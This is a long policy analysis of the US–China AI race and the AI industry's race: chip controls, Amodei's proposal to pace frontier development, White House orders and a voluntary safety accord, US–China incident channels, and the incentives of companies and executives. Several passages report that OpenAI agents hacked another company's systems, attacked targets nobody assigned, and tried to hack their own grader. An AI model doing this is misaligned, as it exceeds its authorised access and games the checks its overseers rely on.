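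A common view is that the United States and China are competing, whether or not anyone calls it a race. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that without those restrictions, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. A vice-president in Tencent's cloud business said in 2025 that its most severe problem was the shortage of chips and computing power. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in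 2026 and 2% in 2027.

These facts show that China wants more chips and that the United States is trying to stop it from getting them, but not what China wants the chips for. A country that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would also need a great many. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since Chinese companies are among its competitors. The United States has loosened the controls at times, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either.

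It is also unclear how much the winner would gain. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of Amodei who agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. In the formula's terms, he is asking why W should be close to 1. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) complains that people who talk of a lead rarely say in which abilities, by how much or for how long, and that they neglect manufacturing, energy and alliances. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, in effect put W near its maximum when he said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

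### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because if the United States got far enough ahead, it could "cash in" part of its lead and spend that time on alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan relies on China not attacking first and on an American government that would want to spend the lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

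The best-known version of the idea is now Amodei's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei writes that two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems that summer. They attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

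By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He does not want development to stop. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

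The plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. They would need the government's help to do this, including permission under competition law. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

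Amodei also wants America to protect its lead in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*. In a television interview, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

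His competitor Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators into his company too. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Companies can agree to admit evaluators more easily than they can agree to slow down, because admitting evaluators does not by itself make a company fall behind.

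### How much time the lead could buy

If China's speed doesn't change, the United States can delay by up to the length of its lead without falling behind. Suppose that American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 19. The Americans could then take up to seven extra months, either all at once by stopping completely or spread out by working more slowly. The table shows how long each choice could last before China drew level.

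| American lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months (counting unreleased models) | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 14 months (if China could no longer follow) | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

A gentle slowdown could last for years, but in each row it adds the same amount of time as a complete stop. The last row is an upper limit, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned. The lead would therefore allow a delay of 7 to 14 months, or less if America wanted to keep some of its lead. Amodei asks for 12 to 24 months, so even the most favourable estimate covers only the lower part of his range.

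Tighter chip controls could lengthen the American lead, but probably not to two years. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, then each doubling adds a little over three months. A two-year lead from computing power alone would require the United States to have roughly 170 times as much as China, even if all copying stopped. By the same arithmetic, American companies that chose restraint and gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead.

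ChinaTalk's author also considers a rule requiring six more months of tests before companies release finished models. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change or even widen. But the rule would not slow how fast capabilities grow inside American companies, where an AI that improves itself could escape control before any release. The author concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead.

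Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks America could not slow down for long enough on its own. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any estimate of America's lead over China. The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. If an extra year of work would solve most of it, America's lead is nearly long enough. If it would take ten years, America would have enough time only under an agreement that includes China.

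### Whether the laggard would sprint

All this assumes that China doesn't speed up when it sees America slow down. The New Indian Express applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay and finds that the essay describes the outcome they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. According to the newspaper, Subversion ends in the model if the laggard fears catastrophe more, but not if its chips are cut off.

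The newspaper is right about what would persuade the laggard, but chips still affect whether the laggard would win by racing. In the last section's example, the leader wins 90% of the time if both sides make the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. If chip controls had first cut its chance to 5%, racing against a paused leader would raise it to only 19%. The controls barely affect the laggard's willingness to pause, since the level of C at which it would join the leader's pause rises only from 3.7 to 3.9.

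Hostility has a larger effect on that threshold. If the laggard expects tolerable treatment after a defeat, so that its W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 3.7 to about 2.3. Chip controls accompanied by talk of a struggle for survival could therefore encourage a sprint even while reducing its chance of success. China's present weakness counts against a sprint. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and its chip shortage is hard to end quickly.

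In November Amodei repeated that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

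A pause of two or three months would use up less than half of the smallest estimate of the lead and provide the first direct evidence of how China responds. That evidence would be hard to interpret, because if Chinese companies slowed down too, they might be showing restraint or might only have run out of American models to learn from.

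## How the rivalry has shaped government policy on AI safety

Since 2024, US officials and advisers have often cited China as a reason to build AI faster or to avoid rules that might slow American companies. They have also asked those companies for tests and audits and have begun talking to Beijing about accidents. The government has not tried a pause in AI development, even for two or three months. The table lists the main American decisions.

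| Date | Decision | Effect on safeguards | China given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Advisers to Congress call for a state-backed race to AGI | None directly | Yes |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's AI order | Companies no longer have to share test results | Partly |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, but keep testing it | Yes |
| May–June 2026 | Trump pulls an order on model reviews, then signs a weaker one | Voluntary review cut from 90 days to 30 | Yes |
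| September 2026 | Trump rejects a slowdown | New limit refused | Yes |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | New controls, all voluntary | No |

### From compulsory reports to voluntary reviews

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission meant systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It gave no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. A freelance journalist objected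 in the Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence". Even if Kuiken was right that everyone was already heading toward AGI, the commission's public call for an American Manhattan Project gave other countries another reason to pursue it.

The commission can only make recommendations, so its report did not remove any safeguards. Trump did remove one on his first day in office in January 2025, when he repealed President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order required companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing their most capable models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused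 on AI security* reports that the new administration's main complaint was that AI safety policies held back American industry. That complaint would apply even without a Chinese rival.

The White House made the rivalry explicit in July 2025 when it published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI funding. But it also told the Commerce Department to test frontier models for national security risks, and called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. The White House evidently thought some safety work was compatible with winning.

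The clearest case of rivalry with China weakening a specific safeguard came in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed banks and officials with its skill at finding software flaws, and Trump was about to sign an order inviting companies to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying that the United States was leading China and everyone else and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

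The version he signed on 2 June gives the government at most 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, finds only one other notable change, a role for the commerce secretary. Both versions were voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the signed order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of models.

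The companies' commercial interests, rather than China, may have been the real reason for the change. A company that waits 90 days to launch a model loses sales whether or not it has a Chinese competitor. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies had wanted a review of only 14 days. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders.

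Competition with China is also a weak argument against this particular safeguard. Like the longer tests discussed in ChinaTalk, the review would have delayed only the release of finished models, and Chinese companies would also have had to wait longer to copy them.

A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that the administration had limited its own options with its early rhetoric. It had taken office opposing "guardrails" and now had no better word for the tests it wanted.

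### A lead that is never large enough

Trump treated AI leadership as a contest with China when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). These reasons are separate, because someone who thinks the danger is overblown can justify continuing without mentioning China.

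Trump and Sacks have both used the US lead over China to argue against slowing down, though they gave different estimates of its size. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after Xi's state visit in late September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said that some people thought it was two years. Epoch's average is seven months. If Trump were right, the United States could take much or all of the 12 to 24 months that Amodei asks for without falling behind. Trump concluded instead that a country in front should protect its lead. Sacks had argued for speed because the lead was only six to nine months.

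Zilan Qian, now at GovAI, heard a similar argument from several people in Washington, who said the United States needed to get further ahead before it could be comfortable with a slower pace. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks that people judge the lead mainly by how threatening China seems. They treat its ambitions and resources as achievements, so better measurements of its models don't reassure them. The demand to get ahead first could therefore block any rule on speed indefinitely. Her evidence is mostly conversations and public debate, but Trump's remarks fit her explanation well. Officials could show that she was wrong by naming a lead at which they would slow down.

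### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers for all AI. Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
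- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They gave safety and public trust as their reasons, not competition with China.

The accord creates no legal duty. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and by what standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as a step back from the June order, because the government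 had planned to examine models itself but now endorsed what Trump called "self-policing".

The accord does, however, cover controls during training, which are important for preventing loss of control and which the June order leaves out. The order applies to finished models before release and deals mainly with cyberattacks. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems that summer did so during OpenAI's own tests, before any release. Controls during training could catch such behaviour earlier if the companies apply them seriously.

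At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but there is still no penalty for breaking it. A separate draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

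### What kind of rule survives

Governments have passed binding laws despite the rivalry. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026.

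Federal politicians of both parties have tried to limit state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some of them. The firm also reports that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to withdraw a model from the European market. China also regulates its own companies. Rules from 2023 require many of them to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Those rules mostly cover the content users see,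 and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may make its AI more capable. They mostly require companies to publish plans, report accidents and assess models before or after release, which takes staff and money but lets training continue. In the models described earlier, a precaution that doesn't slow a company down gives its rivals no advantage, so even a government determined to win can require it. The European law also applies to every company that sells in Europe, including American ones, so within that market no company gains by being less careful than its competitors.

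The federal government makes binding rules when they hold a rival back. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, after Chinese companies had rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. The suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June was also compulsory. Rivalry with China has therefore produced a good deal of regulation, but the compulsory federal measures are aimed at foreigners, and the federal measures on the safety of American models are voluntary.

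The laws in California, New York and Europe are limited evidence of how the US federal government would act under pressure, because the two states don't run national defence and Europe has few companies near the frontier that its rules could slow. China is better evidence, since it is one of the two main rivals and still regulates its own companies. But its leaders have a strong political interest in controlling what people read, and they might have imposed most of those rules even if they had no fear of catastrophe.

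### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump, meanwhile, played down the prospect of new limits. Before meeting Xi, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

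At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue about AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from what they call the technology. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished the summit without a formal AI agreement.

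By mid-November the channel was still not working, and officials relied on direct calls, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent had said on 10 November the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). In the days before the two presidents met again, the United States tightened its chip rules and signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese spokesperson objected to "exclusive groupings".

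Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two sides' accounts differ most about this meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
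|---|---|---|
| The name "super intelligence" (September) | Xi agreed to it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Purpose of the dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Main result on AI safety (November) | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military AI (November) | People must be involved in any military decision | Human control in general, with no specific limits on weapons |

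The Chinese account of the November talks comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the state news agency Xinhua. The part on military AI comes from the foreign ministry's summary, as described in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

The American claim about military decisions rests on a television interview with Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding resembles Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, though Bessent's version covers far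 more.

Relations between the US and China had worsened by early December. The US government warned American companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and China's commerce ministry accused the US of "malicious smearing". WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Trump and Xi still expect to meet later in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

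### Reporting an accident and agreeing to slow down

An incident channel helps keep one country from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but it doesn't address the danger that makes rivals hurry. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. Beijing might take this for an attack and retaliate. A quick call from Washington could prevent that without either country slowing its AI development. Both sides gain from the channel even if they trust each other little, which helps explain why they agreed on it first.

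Even this limited agreement needs work that neither side has finished. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests they would probably report an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress about China's progress, expects them to report only incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If he is right, the governments might not tell each other about near misses that show a model is getting out of control.

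The White House accord contains no promise to report accidents to the government. The California and New York laws require reports, but to state officials. These state laws, which the federal government wants to override, may therefore be the closest thing the United States has to the reporting system that its agreement with China requires.

An agreement to slow down would be much harder, because each side would have to let the other check that it was complying. Trump has ruled out that sort of openness for now. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as relations allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

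The channel could still make a later agreement easier. Officials who exchange honest reports about accidents learn more about how seriously the other side takes the danger. That knowledge matters a great deal in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only for a side that expects the other to cooperate too. Sharing testing methods, which Bessent has also proposed, could help more directly, since each side has less reason to take risks if the other's models are safer.

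It is not yet clear whether "joint guardrails" means anything beyond such exchanges. On the day he announced them, Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump told another interviewer that he would accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". By that standard, he would probably reject a limit on the speed of development, whether or not China agreed to one.

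### Whether each government believes in the danger

A government may race because it accepts a risk it knows about, or because it doesn't think the risk is real. Outsiders see the same policy in both cases, but better evidence of danger is likely to change it only if officials doubt the danger now.

Most of the evidence suggests that officials in Washington don't believe loss of control is a real risk, but are concerned about hacking. The June order acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" (Roll Call, 2026), but its safeguards are mainly against cyberattacks. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He would be unlikely to describe it that way if he thought there was a 10% chance of extinction. Bessent's remark that "nothing else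 would matter" if China took the lead suggests that he might accept a high risk if he believed there was one, but it doesn't show that he believes this.

Between September and November, Trump went from talking about leaving AI exactly where it was to worrying that it might be "too super". The change would fit someone who had doubted the danger and was starting to take it more seriously after a summer and autumn of incidents. Politics could also explain it, since a series of technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. So far, his requirements for companies have changed less than his language.

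China's record looks more like acceptance of a known risk. It has continued to develop frontier AI despite the warnings from Xi, *Qiushi* and the cyberspace regulator, and its public rules do little to restrict research, the stage at which such a system would first appear.

That reading is less certain than the one for Washington. Chinese leaders may believe AI is dangerous but, like the engineers who spoke to Mint, see little danger in companies that are still catching up. They would then think that the risk comes from the leading American companies, and that China adds little to it by following several months behind. That view will become harder to hold as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

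## Why the motive applies to companies and individuals too

The American government has left most decisions about how carefully to build AI to the companies that build it. Companies and the people who run them also have rivals, and the accepted-risk formula applies to anyone who would mind losing to a rival, even if they have no territory to defend.

### The argument, premise by premise

An actor has a reason to accept more risk because of a rival if three things are true:

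1. If the actor waits, the rival may build the technology first.
2. The actor would mind this, either because it expects the rival to lose control or because it wants to win for its own sake.
3. By going ahead, the actor makes the rival less likely to win.

The motive doesn't depend on armies or borders. The first premise is hard to doubt for a frontier company, since several others are openly trying to build the same technology. The third premise is weakest for a small actor, because a company far behind the leaders won't stop them by taking risks of its own.

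Rendall and colleagues write mainly about the United States and China, but they say that market competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints just as an arms race could. They also cite writers who think superintelligence might let even a non-state actor take over the world, in which case a company could gain as much as a country. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) treats large technology companies as rivals to governments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American, racing "against each other".

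Smaller states fit the argument less well. The Middle East Institute, a think tank, reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each want to lead their region in AI. But oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that only the United States and China need to be first. Other countries can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because models that anyone can download usually come close to the frontier within months. Such a country loses little by coming second, so it has little reason to take the risk of building its own superintelligence.

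An investor has the motive only after backing one side. A fund with equal stakes in three competing companies doesn't much mind which wins, although it still wants the industry to grow. Factions within a government can have the motive as well. Suppose an army and a civilian ministry each want to run the national AI project, which will go to whichever shows results first. Each then has a reason to cut its tests short, even if no foreign country is racing.

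### How little of the harm a company would pay for

A company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases an AI that causes $100 trillion of harm. Even if the courts took everything it owned, the victims would recover at most 1% of their losses. The shareholders would lose the value of their shares, but the law would not make them pay the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time of its trial against Musk, so it could have paid for less than 1% of such a disaster.

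If the company expects to gain $50 billion from an early launch, the launch is profitable as long as the risk of the disaster is below 5%, because 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. For the world as a whole, the expected harm outweighs that gain once the risk is above 0.05%. The company would therefore accept a risk up to a hundred times as high, even if a court was certain to find it liable.

A rival makes the difference larger. If being beaten would also leave the company's shares worthless, a safe defeat is no better for the shareholders than a catastrophe. In the formula, C is then 0 and W is 1. This is the "Better dead than Red" view again, although here it follows from the company's finances and doesn't require hatred of the rival. The table uses the main example from earlier, in which the rival has an 80% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of then losing control.

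| Whose interests count | W | C | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the main example | 1 | 9 | 22% |
| Shareholders, if a beaten company is worth nothing | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Shareholders, if a beaten company keeps half the winner's value | 0.5 | 0 | 48% |
| Public that doesn't mind which company wins | 0 | any | 16% |

The last row shows how a race between companies differs from one between states. Many Americans would mind if China won, so they share some of their government's wish to win. Few have much reason to care whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins. When one of these companies accepts extra risk to beat the other, the gain goes mostly to its owners and staff, while everyone shares the danger.

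Tan proposes making developers liable, but this would help only up to the value of the company. Pavel and colleagues suggest uniform rules on when a developer is liable. These would make claims harder to escape but would not give the company more money to pay them. A government could raise that limit by requiring insurance or a large deposit before launch, though no insurer could cover $100 trillion.

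The shareholder rows exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the people who make a company's decisions would also die in an extinction. Many shareholders would also lose far more than their stake in the developer. A pension fund that owns part of thousands of companies would suffer if an AI wrecked the economy, however small its holding in the company responsible. Limited liability therefore distorts decisions most when a disaster would harm other people, such as the patients of a foreign hospital that an AI shuts down. When the risk is extinction, decisions depend more on what the people in charge want for themselves.

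### What the person in charge stands to gain

A leader may want money, a place in history or a longer life. Any of these can make a leader reluctant to wait, and the hope of a longer life does so even without a rival. Suppose a chief executive has a 1% chance of dying each year and believes that a safe superintelligence would end ageing. If he cares only about his own survival, he would accept almost a 10% risk of extinction to avoid a ten-year wait, because he has almost a 10% chance of dying during it. If his yearly chance of dying were 3%, he would accept a risk of about 26%. Someone who also cares about their children, or about strangers, would accept much less.

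Prestige depends more on what the rival does. Only one team can be the first to build AGI, so a founder who wants the credit loses it if another team wins, even if that team's AI is safe and benefits everyone. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI was a reminder of how far AI's future depends on a few powerful figures and "their personal rivalries" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI (2024) says that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority of its shares, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive, and that he left after his co-founders refused. OpenAI published that account while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had an interest in making him look power-hungry.

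In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that he was less worried about overspending on AI than about being late. Overspending mainly hurts Meta's shareholders, so the remark is weak evidence of what risk of catastrophe he would accept. He may also think that risk is small. In 2016 he called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and much less likely to come true than disasters from disease or violence, according to a journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If he still thinks so, he is not knowingly accepting a large risk to everyone's lives.

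### "Better us than someone less careful"

OpenAI began with the first two premises. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before.

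Founders who say this may mean that the rival is more likely to lose control of its AI, or that it would misuse its victory. Musk's messages are mostly about misuse. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Tom's Hardware, he was also concerned that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". Two months later he said that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. In the formula, a fear of misuse corresponds to a high W, not a high r. A newcomer can address that fear just by stopping Google from winning, even if its own AI is no safer than Google's.

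Musk also thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10% but perhaps not above 50%, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is often good advice in business, where unnecessary effort wastes money. In a race to build a dangerous technology, overestimating a rival also means accepting too much risk, although Musk was only starting a laboratory at this point, not launching a superintelligence.

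Once OpenAI existed, it had to keep up with Google's laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, in pay and computing power. On the day of its launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. In July 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI's page reproduces his list of what a company needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", which began with having the best AI results every year. OpenAI had started as a non-profit, but its founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and in 2019 they added a company that could pay investors a limited profit.

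After OpenAI released its GPT-3 model in 2020, researchers alarmed by how fast the company was moving left and founded Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Musk started xAI in March 2023. Google then had three serious challengers instead of one, and at least two of them began because their founders did not trust the company in the lead at the time.

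A careful newcomer can still make the world less safe. The table starts with an established company that has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, then adds a newcomer that is twice as careful and has a 30% chance of winning the race.

| Situation | Established company's risk | Newcomer's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 20% | – | 20% |
| Newcomer enters and nothing else changes | 20% | 10% | 17% |
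| Established company hurries in response | 25% | 10% | 20.5% |
| Newcomer hurries too | 25% | 15% | 22% |

In the last row, the danger is higher than if the newcomer had never entered, even though the newcomer is still the more careful of the two companies. Its founders could honestly say "better us than them", but they would be comparing only the two possible winners and leaving out how their entry changes the race.

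Founders are also likely to misjudge this, because the people most confident that they will do good are the ones who start companies. Rendall and colleagues call a similar problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several well-meaning actors determines the outcome. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the world needs their laboratory, there is a 65% chance that at least one group will start its laboratory. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

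Within a month of OpenAI's launch, an outsider, whose name is redacted, emailed the founders to object to their plan to publish their research, saying that the approach "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. His answer addressed the danger of giving away the technology, but not the danger of adding a competitor.

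Anthropic's defenders can point to benefits that the table omits. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, develop safety techniques that others copy and make promises that pressure competitors. Altman, for example, matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. A group without a frontier model could have proposed outside evaluation but would have had no such model of its own to evaluate. Whether these benefits outweigh the extra speed depends on what Google and OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

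### China as an argument in Washington

Companies also use the race between states to influence the rules they work under. An article in Transformer describes the comments OpenAI sent the White House in March 2025, when the government was preparing its AI Action Plan. The comments mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. Most of the article's detail comes from research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim.

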